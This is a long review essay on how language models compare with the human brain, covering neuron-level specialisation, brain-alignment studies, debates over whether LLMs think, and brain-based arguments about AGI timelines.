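Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about whether language is partly the medium of thought or only a means of communicating it, as *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* explains. Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025), in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, hold that linguistic factors are critical to conscious thinking. They scanned native signers of Japanese Sign Language during picture puzzles and signed stories to look for what the two tasks have in common.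 *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* describes poorer reasoning in people with aphasia or delayed language.

Poorer reasoning in some patients is compatible with separate networks for language and reasoning, because a large stroke can damage several networks. A patient who loses language but can still reason is therefore stronger evidence on whether the networks are separate than one who loses both. But most people with aphasia learned to reason before they lost their language, so their cases suggest that an adult can reason without language but leave open whether a child could learn to reason without it.

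Mahowald and colleagues warn that people easily confuse skill with language and skill at reasoning. Fluent speech normally comes from someone who thinks, so people credit fluent machines with thought, as they did even with Eliza, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model that reasons badly must also be a bad model of language. In 2024 Mahowald and colleagues judged that LLMs had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so that verdict is out of date. They also suggested that a model might need parts that specialise in linguistic form, separate from the parts that reason, to use language as people do, and that suggestion is still useful.

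### The same division inside language models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for such specialised parts. They gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. The tasks cover four domains, and the researchers matched each domain to a brain network. Eight tasks test language, 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object will float, and nine test social reasoning. They matched physical reasoning to the brain's intuitive physics network and social reasoning to the theory of mind network, which people use to reason about other minds.

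Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. "132 − 129 =" becomes "130 − 129 =". Someone called Ali wins a competition in one version and loses it in the other, so the right description of Ali's feelings changes from joyful to sad. The researchers kept only pairs in which a model answered both versions correctly. They then used attribution patching, a method for estimating how much each neuron contributes to the answer:

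1. Run both versions through the model and record how active each neuron is in each. A neuron here is a unit in the part of a layer that processes each token's vector on its own, apart from attention.
2. Calculate each neuron's gradient, which is how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activity changed slightly.
3. Multiply the difference in activity by the gradient, and add up the results over all the pairs in the task.

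For one neuron and one pair, the score is

(activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × gradient

Suppose a neuron has an activity of 2.0 after "the keys on the table" and 0.5 after "the key on the table", and its gradient is 0.4. Its score is the difference in activity times the gradient, 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Another neuron might react far more strongly to the difference between "keys" and "key" but have no effect on the choice between "are" and "is", so its gradient and score would be zero. Measuring a neuron's effect directly would require replacing its activity and running the model again, but these models have between one and three million such neurons. Attribution patching estimates the effect of all of them at once, on the assumption that the output changes in proportion to the activity.

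For each task, Han and colleagues picked the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, and tasks in different domains by 3.0%. With 2,000 neurons selected per task, two tasks would share roughly 460 neurons if they were in the same domain and 120 if they were in different domains. Two random selections of that size from two million neurons would share about two, so even tasks in different domains share many more neurons than expected by chance.

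The pattern held in all six models. When an algorithm sorted the tasks into four groups by their neurons alone, the groups came close to matching the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The neurons for all four domains are mostly in the same middle and later layers, but those for language also appear in the early layers. Han and colleagues think the models first parse the sentence and then reason about it.

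Overlap doesn't prove that the model uses the neurons to solve the tasks, so the researchers also ran ablations. They took the top neurons for one task, such as addition, and tested the model on another, such as predicting what a short program prints. During the test they replaced the activity of the addition neurons with their activity on the altered version of the program. If the model uses those neurons to read programs, the replacement pushes it towards the wrong answer. Across all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

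| Domain | Matching brain network | Tasks | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | Multiple demand | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | Intuitive physics | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | Theory of mind | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The headline figure depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the average loss to about 19 points. The effect is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two kinds of loss is not statistically significant.

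The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Replacing a neuron's activity with its value on the altered problem both disables the neuron and feeds the model misleading information. Han and colleagues tried milder methods on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. When they set the neurons to their average activity, the loss within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Losses were still larger within domains than across them under every method, so the specialisation is real, but much of the damage in the original test comes from the misleading information.

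The separation also fades when the researchers include more neurons. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, the neurons for tasks in the same domain overlap by 14.1% and those for tasks in different domains by 10.2%. A small core of neurons is specialised, and a much larger group is used for many kinds of task.

In one example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car differs from one kept at room temperature, with the top 5% of neurons for either language or physical reasoning set to zero. With the language neurons zeroed, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors, and with the physical-reasoning neurons zeroed, it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. Neurologists look for the same kind of double dissociation in patients, where one injury impairs only language and another only reasoning.

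### Why GPT-2 lacks the finer pattern

The domains also differ in vocabulary, since physical problems mention objects and social ones mention people and feelings. The overlap could therefore reflect a problem's topic instead of the reasoning it requires. In one of two tests of this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their text, using four measures. The best measure scored 0.39 in matching the four domains, half the neurons' score.

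They also repeated the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights and can represent the meanings of such words but can't do the reasoning. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. GPT-2 solved both versions of a problem 77% of the time in language, 3% in formal reasoning, 5% in physical reasoning and 9% in social reasoning. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 did worse than guessing on reasoning because it tended to pick the same answer for both versions, so one of the two was wrong.

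This explains why the finer pattern is missing. Attribution patching finds neurons that turn a difference between two problems into a difference between two answers, so there are none to find in a model that gives both problems the same answer. The GPT-2 result therefore shows that the tasks and the method do not produce the pattern by themselves. It is less informative about what causes the pattern in larger models, because GPT-2 differs from them in size and training as well as ability.

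### Does a shared division of labour mean a shared mechanism?

Han and colleagues compare their result to convergent evolution. Bats and birds evolved wings separately, which suggests that wings are a good way to fly. If brains and language models both separate language from several kinds of reasoning, perhaps any system that does all of these things benefits from keeping them apart. Han and colleagues suggest that the separation prevents interference. A model that keeps arithmetic and grammar in different neurons can learn more about one without overwriting the other. Another theory is that brains specialise to save energy, since they use about a fifth of the body's energy and activating fewer neurons at a time uses less. Language models are under no such pressure in training, so saving energy can't be necessary for specialisation.

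This is a better argument for similarity than a brain score, because it concerns how a model produces its answers. But as with wings, the same solution can have quite different parts. A bat's wing is skin stretched over long fingers, and a bird's is made of feathers. Knowing that a model uses one set of neurons for addition and another for grammar doesn't show how it adds. The models and the brain could both have neurons specialised for arithmetic but use different methods to do it. Of the three senses of resemblance set out earlier, the result supports similar organisation, which is more than similar behaviour and less than a similar mechanism.

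The human half of the comparison is also weaker than the model half. Han and colleagues did not record brain activity. They assigned tasks to brain networks based on earlier research, and they say that nobody has tested many of these tasks in a scanner. Some assignments rest only on a network's general description. Assignments can also be debatable. For example, Mahowald and colleagues list physical reasoning among the tasks that engage the multiple demand network, which also handles logic and arithmetic, while Han and colleagues give physical reasoning its own network. Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, co-wrote both papers.

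A stronger test would scan people as they do all 46 tasks and check whether the tasks that share neurons in the models also share regions in the brain. Similarly, Han and colleagues suggest using the models to predict which human brain network a new task will engage.

### People and models at work on the same problems

A few researchers have recorded people as they reason. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) gave 25 people 400 puzzles. Each puzzle was a row of icons in a pattern such as ABCDDCBA with the last icon missing, and participants chose it from four options. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) and tracked participants' gaze. Eight models with 2 to 72 billion weights solved the same puzzles with words in place of icons. People averaged 83% correct, the three largest models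 scored between 75% and 82%, and all eight models averaged 41%.

Pinier and colleagues compared brains with models using representational similarity analysis. They calculated how differently a brain responded to each of the 28 possible pairs of eight patterns, did the same for a model, and checked whether the two sets of differences matched. Because this method doesn't fit hundreds of weights, it avoids a problem with flexible regression, which can make very different systems look alike.

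The correlation between the models and EEG signals from the front of the head averaged 0.609 in the 24 people with complete recordings while they inspected the puzzles. Only about 1% of all possible relabellings of the eight patterns matched as well. The correlation was 0.162 for signals from around the moment of response and 0.024 for signals from the rest period before each puzzle, so the match is not a general property of EEG.

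The models reached 0.609 when compared with an average over all the participants, but only 0.188 when compared with one person at a time. Much of that drop is noise, since one person's signals matched the average of everyone else's at only 0.238. The models came fairly close to that level, but it is a low standard.

Two other explanations remain possible. How long people looked at the icons also varied with the pattern and correlated with the brain signals. The patterns differ in how many distinct icons they contain, so a model and a brain could both be responding to ABCDEEDC being visually busier than AAABAAAB. Pinier and colleagues write that their results do not establish a shared reasoning mechanism.

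Their behavioural results show that a more accurate model does not necessarily resemble people more closely. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, solved only 32% of the puzzles, but the patterns it found hard were largely the ones people found hard (r = 0.78). Llama-3.3-70B was among the most accurate models, but its difficulties matched people's much less closely (r = 0.42).

*Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) compared fMRI recordings of 170 people thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects with about 20 models of 270 million to 72 billion weights, again through representational similarity. In the default mode network, a set of brain areas that neuroscientists link to creative thought, larger models matched the recordings better (r = 0.55), and so did models whose own ideas scored as more original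 (r = 0.52). Neither relationship appeared when people listed an object's properties, or in a brain network involved in movement and sensation.

These results are more fragile than the correlations suggest. The link with size appeared when the researchers used the model's vector for the last token of the prompt, and the link with originality appeared when they averaged over all the tokens. Each link was weaker under the other method, and both weakened once the models had begun to write their answers, when a model would be doing its creative work. The match with the default mode network was usually about as strong when people listed properties as when they thought of unusual uses, so the overall match is not specific to creativity.

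Training also changed how closely models matched the brain. A version of Llama with 8 billion weights, trained on the output of a reasoning model, matched negatively with the brain activity behind people's more creative ideas once it was generating answers. A version trained for creativity kept a positive match. Ismayilzada and colleagues suspect that training models to find single correct answers may reduce their ability to come up with varied ideas. If so, so-called thinking models could be better at reasoning but, in this respect, less like a creative human brain.

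### Thinking time in people and thinking models

Thinking models make another comparison possible, because the length of their chain of thought is a rough measure of effort. De Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of reasoning problem and found that problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, extended this comparison to abduction, the search for the best explanation of incomplete evidence. Participants read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. Arthur chose this task because the form of such a problem doesn't show how hard it is, whereas a model might have learned that some forms of logic puzzle usually need longer answers.

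The study covered 160 problems, and 120 people did 40 each. Longer problems take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing models with people. The correlation between the number of tokens a thinking model used and people's response times then ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven models. The best model accounted for 30% of the variation in response times, or 35% of what any model could have explained given the noise. Size was a poor predictor of how well a model matched people, and one with 20 billion weights did better than one with about a trillion.

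People and models also made similar mistakes. People were correct 82.5% of the time on problems that the thinking model DeepSeek-R1 got right, and 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong.

It is less clear that this match depends much on special training in reasoning. DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training, reached 0.20 when asked to work step by step, and its difference from R1 (0.33) was not statistically significant. Averaging many runs of the same model strengthened the match, just as averaging over many people makes response times more reliable.

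In one of several critical replies to De Varda and colleagues' paper, Vankov and colleagues argue that correlations without causation cannot support claims that people and LLMs reason alike. Almost any problem-solver takes longer on hard problems, and a chess program may well spend more time on positions that people find difficult. The token count is also an uncertain measure of effort. Arthur notes that on some tasks models do as well with meaningless filler tokens as with a written chain of thought. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing a model's reasoning budget does not change how well its effort matches people's.

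Arthur treats the match as a possible sign of constraints on any system that solves such problems, and accepts that it is not evidence of a common mechanism. He adds that it "does not license anthropomorphizing or increased trust in model outputs".

### Making a model less like a brain

These correlations cannot show whether a model needs its resemblance to the brain to work well, but an intervention can. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to predict the brain badly. They took three small models, BERT, GPT-2 and a Llama model with one billion weights, and added an output that predicted fMRI recordings from each model's internal vectors. They trained this output to improve its predictions while adjusting the rest of the model to make those predictions fail. They also kept training the model to predict text. The recordings came from eight people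 who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who read stories from a radio programme.

This procedure could harm a model for reasons unrelated to the brain, so Merlin and Toneva gave other copies the same training with the scans in shuffled order, which left no real brain information to remove. They then compared the two kinds of copy on more than 200 datasets that test whether a model's vectors carry information about grammar, meaning and simple reasoning. They counted how often one kind beat the other by a statistically significant margin.

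The copies that predicted the brain badly lost more often overall, although they predicted text about equally well. The evidence was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on the *Harry Potter* recordings and was inconsistent on the others, where the training had removed less of the model's match to the brain. Averaged over all the models and recordings, the losses were not significant within any single area, such as grammar or meaning. In the opposite experiment, copies trained to predict the brain better beat the control copies in every setting, but they did not always beat the original model.

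Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but a more cautious reading fits their results equally well. The training removes whatever information in the model predicts brain activity, and much of that is information about language, which the tests also measure. For example, sentence length predicts brain recordings surprisingly well and is also one of the linguistic phenomena in the benchmark. A model that lost its information about sentence length would get worse at both predicting the recordings and passing the tests, even if it had never processed language as a brain does. The experiment shows that the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with the information about language, and that the overlap matters for these tests.

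The main advantage of intervening in a model is that it can show what the model needs. A correlation can come from a feature that the model contains but never uses, while a change that damages performance must have affected something the model needs. Ablation can also test for selectivity, as Han and colleagues did when they showed that removing language neurons barely affects arithmetic. Neuroscientists can rarely do anything comparable to people. A stroke destroys whole areas of tissue wherever the blood supply fails, so researchers have to find patients whose injuries suit the question.

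But every intervention here was on a model, so none of them tests whether the brain works the same way. The interventions also left out thinking models, the systems most naturally compared with human reasoners. Han and colleagues' six models date from 2024 and early 2025, none is a thinking model, and their tasks call for an immediate answer with no chain of thought. Arthur studied thinking models, but only by counting their tokens and checking their answers. Neither study tested how a thinking model's neurons divide the work over thousands of tokens of reasoning, or whether that looks anything like a person working through a problem.

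## Arguments from brain resemblance to thought and to AGI

A language model could resemble a brain in several ways and still not think, or think without resembling a brain. Anyone who uses brain recordings and ablations to draw a conclusion about whether models think therefore also needs a premise about which features of a brain matter for thinking. People who argue that models don't think because they differ from brains need such a premise too, and they often leave it unstated.

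Brain scores are weak evidence that language models think. They mostly concern the brain's language network, and a model could match that network perfectly and still be unable to reason. Han and colleagues found groups of neurons in models for different kinds of reasoning. This is better evidence, but it shows how a model organises its abilities, not whether those abilities amount to thought.

### Objections from the differences

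In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'*, Emily Bender (2024) describes language as a system that pairs forms with meanings. She objects that language models train only on the forms, so they can't learn the meanings. In her view, they also have no intention to communicate anything, and the reader supplies the sense. In 2021 she and her co-authors coined the term "stochastic parrots" for systems that string words together by probability "without any reference to meaning".

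Bender is right that the training text doesn't come with meanings attached. But text can contain a lot of information that no single sentence states. For example, a person can draw a map of forty towns from a table of the distances between them. The map may be a mirror image, and it won't show what any of the towns is like, but it will correctly show which towns lie between which others. Bender's critics can reply that a model recovers this kind of structure from text, and that such structure is a large part of meaning. Bender thinks people's understanding of the world comes from their culture, history and relationships with others, and that a program has none of these.

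People also know things because they have bodies. Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, points to what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, things people can do but can't easily explain, such as riding a bicycle. The blogger rollofthedice2 answers in *The Larger Language Mistake* that a detailed enough description would let a reader work out what riding involves, though perhaps not what it feels like. Even if Riley is right, the objection only limits what a model trained on text can know. It doesn't show that the model can't think, since people who have never ridden a bicycle can still think.

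In *Talking about Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan is more concerned with our intuitions. He writes that people evolved to live together over millions of years, so they can usually assume that they understand each other. He thinks it a serious mistake to apply the same intuitions to systems "so profoundly different from humans in their underlying operation". This is a good reason to distrust the impression that a chatbot thinks, but it isn't evidence that the impression is wrong.

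Another complaint is that the models only predict the next word. Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*, describes a reply by James Somers, who wrote the New Yorker essay "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking". Somers starts from a definition of thinking as using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen, and notes that next-token prediction looks rather like that. On this definition, a model's reliance on prediction doesn't rule out that it thinks. But the definition is broad enough to include a weather simulation, which few people would say thinks.

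The economist Brad DeLong wants to drop the vocabulary of thought altogether. DeLong, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co*, calls LLMs kernel smoothers. A kernel smoother estimates the answer for a new input by averaging the answers to known inputs, with more weight on the nearby ones:

estimate at x = [sum over known points i of K(x, xᵢ) × yᵢ] ÷ [sum over known points i of K(x, xᵢ)]

Here yᵢ is the known answer at xᵢ, and K is a weight that shrinks as xᵢ gets further from x. If the known answers are 10 and 30 and their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the estimate is 15. DeLong argues that a language model has to interpolate in some way like this, because almost nothing that people type is in its training text. He estimates that a twenty-word string has less than a 0.1% chance of having been written before, unless it is a quotation, a cliché or boilerplate.

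DeLong was answering Scott Cunningham, who had written about a study of Anthropic's model Claude. When researchers asked Claude for a rhyming poem, it activated features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. Cunningham called this planning. DeLong thinks the word "brain" in Cunningham's title makes it harder to understand why the models behave as they do.

Literal averaging over neighbours can't explain much of this. Knowing that 96 and 98 are not prime doesn't help determine whether 97 is. A kernel smoother could get primes right only if its K treated numbers with similar divisors as close, and learning to do that would mean learning something about division. DeLong himself says the "Deep Magic" of LLMs lies in how they interpolate. If interpolation just means going from cases the model has seen to cases it hasn't, a child who learns addition from examples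 and then adds two new numbers is also interpolating. We therefore can't tell whether a method is crude or clever just from the fact that it interpolates.

Some evidence from 2025 suggested that language models' reasoning was often crude. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a test in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. Every model tested did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals. We'd expect this from a system that matches a problem to similar ones in which every number matters. The models are now more than a year old, though, and whether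 such failures show a lack of reasoning is disputed.

### Anthropocentric bias

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that people who guard against anthropomorphism often fall into the opposite bias, holding models to human standards without justifying those standards. They distinguish a system's performance, or how closely its behaviour meets the standard for a task, from its competence, or its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student's exam result, for example, can misrepresent their competence if they cheat or are nervous. Millière and Rathkopf think people who study LLMs look hard for cases where a model performs well without being competent, but hardly ever for cases where a competent model performs badly.

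They call one form of the bias auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack that ability. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues reported that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When he put a few examples in the models' prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

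The same thinking model can fail a hard maths problem when it is allowed only a short chain of thought and solve it when allowed a longer one. A researcher who tested it only with the short one would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't do the maths.

This defence can go too far. Webb and colleagues found that LLMs match or beat the average person on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzle also requires counting positions, which LLMs do badly without tools. That may be true, but if researchers can blame every failure on a missing side skill, no failure will count against a model.

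Millière and Rathkopf propose looking inside the model to check whether a failure comes from the parts that explain its successes or from other parts. Researchers can't always do this yet. In the kiwi problem, blaming other parts looks like a weak excuse anyway, because solving a word problem requires ignoring irrelevant information.

Their other form of the bias, mechanistic chauvinism, bears more directly on brain comparisons. It is the assumption that a model's success isn't genuine if its method differs from people's. In their example, a model that had memorised an enormous table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it couldn't do any sum outside the table. A model that had learned a general procedure would be competent, even if no person has ever added numbers that way, because competence depends on how widely the method works. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond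 the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, see a similar assumption in the idea that LLMs must reason in natural language.

One objection is that people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and LLMs learned from human text, so human thinking is the right standard for judging them. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a starting point but object to building human details into the definition of an ability. If "reasoning" means reasoning with neurons, it follows from the definition alone that no program can reason, and we have learned nothing about programs.

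Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, responds to a commentary in Nature which argued that AGI had already arrived because LLMs show enough breadth and depth by the standard we apply to people. He traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. On this view, a model can have a mind without physically resembling a brain. Someone who rejects functionalism may not be persuaded by any amount of ability or any brain score. This disagreement is older than LLMs, and brain recordings can't resolve it.

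### Brain-like, so AGI is near

AGI is defined by what a system can do, so a forecaster can leave open whether the system thinks. Several arguments about timelines still depend on the brain. The simplest is:

1. Language models resemble brains.
2. Brains are generally intelligent.
3. A system that resembles a brain has most of what general intelligence requires.
4. So language models have most of what AGI requires, and AGI is near.

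The evidence supports premise 1 only in a limited sense, mostly for the language network. Premise 3 is weaker. A chimpanzee's brain resembles a human brain far more closely than any language model does, yet chimpanzees don't do physics, which suggests that a small difference in design can make a very large difference in ability.

The argument also doesn't support the word "near" in its conclusion. A system might have nine of the ten things it needs, and the tenth might take one year or fifty to find. Resemblance hasn't been a good gauge of progress either. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' study, the models' reasoning kept improving after their match with the brain had peaked, so a forecaster who relied on brain scores would have wrongly concluded that the models had stopped improving.

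### Language is not thought, so LLMs cannot reach AGI

Riley used neuroscience to argue the opposite in The Verge's *Large language mistake*, which appeared in late November 2025. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik praised the essay, and within days a federal district court in the United States had cited it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. LLMs are models of language.
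2. In people, thinking is largely independent of language.
3. So a better model of language is not a better model of thinking.
4. AGI requires thinking.
5. So better and better LLMs give us little reason to expect AGI.

Evidence from brain scans and from people with aphasia supports premise 2 well. The mistake is in step 3, because the two premises use "language" in different senses. In premise 2 it means the brain's system for producing and understanding sentences, while in premise 1 it means everything people have written down, including proofs, computer programs and arguments about what to do next. A model that predicts the next line of a proof well has to learn something about proofs as well as grammar.

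Riley relies on a neuroscience paper in which Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language "only reflects, rather than gives rise to," the sophistication of human thought. As rollofthedice2 points out, a reflection must share some of the structure of what it reflects. Even if the brain processes language and reasoning in separate places, text can still contain information about reasoning.

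Riley also offers a thought experiment in which a person who loses language can still think, but an LLM that loses it has nothing left. This compares removing one ability from a person with removing everything from a model. The fair comparison is to disable only the model's grammar neurons. When Han and colleagues did this, the model still got the physics of a rubber band right.

His boldest claim is that an LLM may remix what we know in interesting ways but will remain "a dead-metaphor machine". He argues that great scientists grow dissatisfied with the ideas they inherit, and that an LLM can't be dissatisfied with its training data.

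A test came the following year, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how closely the number of primes follows a simple estimate. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had found all the steps valid. OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, Navier–Stokes, in September.

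Claude didn't produce the proof alone. Alpöge chose the direction, starting with an easier case and then moving to one that seemed to suit a combination of two ideas. By his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Claude came up with a crucial idea near the end.

The proof is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs imitate how people communicate and do no reasoning. If remixing can settle the most famous open question in mathematics, then calling the proof a remix, as Riley could, doesn't show that LLMs are very limited. The proof is weaker evidence against his point about new ideas, because Riemann posed the question in terms that people had already developed, and answering it may not have required a new way of seeing the subject. Whether it did is hard to check, because no readable version of the proof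 exists. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof is still valid, though a mechanistic chauvinist would hold its unreadability against Claude.

The proof doesn't refute the narrower claim Riley made in a follow-up post, that scaling up linguistic data won't be enough. Developers now also train thinking models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, so we can infer little from the models' success in mathematics about what training on text alone would have achieved. Riley may well be right about text, but his claim is no longer an argument against LLMs as companies build them. The proof also doesn't show that AGI has arrived, because mathematics is unusual in that a computer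 can check every step, and because a mathematician chose the problem and guided the work.

### Enough computing power, so AGI is near

A third argument treats the brain as a measure of how much computation intelligence requires. Its supporters often compare AI with flight. Birds are intricate and efficient, but engineers built working aeroplanes soon after they had engines as powerful as a bird's muscles, without copying feathers or flapping.

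1. A human brain reaches adult intelligence after a certain amount of computation.
2. Machines have lacked general intelligence mainly because they lacked that much computing power.
3. Developers can now afford it.
4. So AGI is near.

Estimates of the amount in premise 1 can easily be wrong. Suppose a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, it would perform 10²⁴ operations. If the true rate is up to a hundred times lower or higher, the total could be anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶. The total also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the design a newborn starts with.

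The largest language models of 2022 already took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and they were not AGI. So on the middle estimate, matching the brain's computation was not enough with the methods of the time. Supporters can reply that the brain's computation is really higher, or that good models may take years to follow the first ones, as good aeroplanes did. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the argument hard to test and push back its forecast date for AGI.

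Most of the doubt is about premise 2. Power was the bottleneck for flight, but the bottleneck for AI might be power or an idea that nobody has had yet, and we can't learn which from the history of aeroplanes. The comparison does support the more modest claim that the brain's complexity is little reason to think AGI must be difficult, because evolution tends to produce complicated designs even where simple ones would do. The argument also doesn't depend on LLMs resembling brains, since an aeroplane is not much like a bird.

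### A more brain-like method is still to come

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, also starts from the brain, but he concludes that LLMs are the wrong kind of system. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) comes to this:

1. The human cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm, and it can learn anything from language to running a company.
2. The whole design has to fit in the genome, which is rather small, so the algorithm must be fairly simple.
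3. LLMs use a different kind of algorithm, and neither scale nor further training will ever make up for that.
4. So AGI has to wait until someone discovers a method more like the brain's.

Byrnes expects this discovery to be sudden and dangerous. He guesses that the new method will need about one consumer gaming graphics chip to reach human level, and 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence. He puts the wait at "probably 5–25 years" but adds that nobody really knows.

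Premise 3 is the weakest, and Byrnes says he believes it but won't argue for it in the post. His test of AGI is whether a system could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. The cortex proves that some algorithm can do this but leaves open whether others can, just as the existence of birds left open whether propellers would work. Premise 2 is open to doubt too, because a simple learning algorithm might still depend on many finely tuned details that the genome supplies.

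Some people ask why, if such a powerful method exists, nobody has found it. Byrnes answers that the Riemann hypothesis also remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and that didn't mean there was no proof. His logic holds up, but the example is now awkward for him because the proof came from work with an LLM. Byrnes also expects LLMs to help find the new method only in the way that earlier research tools, such as Google and the programming library PyTorch, have helped, which already seems to understate their usefulness.

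The general reply to Byrnes is that forecasts became short because of LLMs. The cortex was as good a proof in 1960 as it is today that intelligence is possible, but it was no basis for dating AGI then and isn't now. If LLMs are a dead end, forecasters should discard most of the evidence that shortened their timelines, and something like 5–25 years is then a fair guess. If they are not, LLMs may reach AGI before anyone has worked out the cortex, or may do much of the work of finding the new method. This last possibility matters a great deal for a forecast, though Byrnes says he isn't sure he even cares about it, since he is mainly worried about what happens after the discovery.

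Byrnes also complains that campaigns against AGI concentrate on LLMs. Researchers who deny that LLMs are the path to AGI, and want to replace them with something more powerful, can therefore present themselves as the campaigners' allies. If he is right, telling the public that today's models are nothing like a brain could make research into brain-like models look safe.

### What forecasters relied on in late 2026

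The forecasters who expect AGI soonest hardly use comparisons with the brain. They look at how much AI is speeding up AI research. Much of the recent evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

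METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that judgment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) turns this into a forecast. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment. She reasons that progress comes from more computing power and better methods, and that AI mostly speeds up the methods. If extra computing power normally supplies half of all progress and can't be sped up, the other half has to triple for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra estimates that methods must improve two to three times as fast.

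Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, and discovering methods three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Because new methods also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, she guesses that AI now speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold. Staff informally report a speedup of about twelvefold. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

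The result is sensitive to METR's estimate. Starting from 1.4 instead of 2, the same steps give a 1.8-fold improvement in methods and only about a 3.2-fold speed-up in labour. The calculation doesn't involve brains, unlike Cotra's well-known 2020 report, which estimated when transformative AI would arrive partly from the amount of computation in a human brain.

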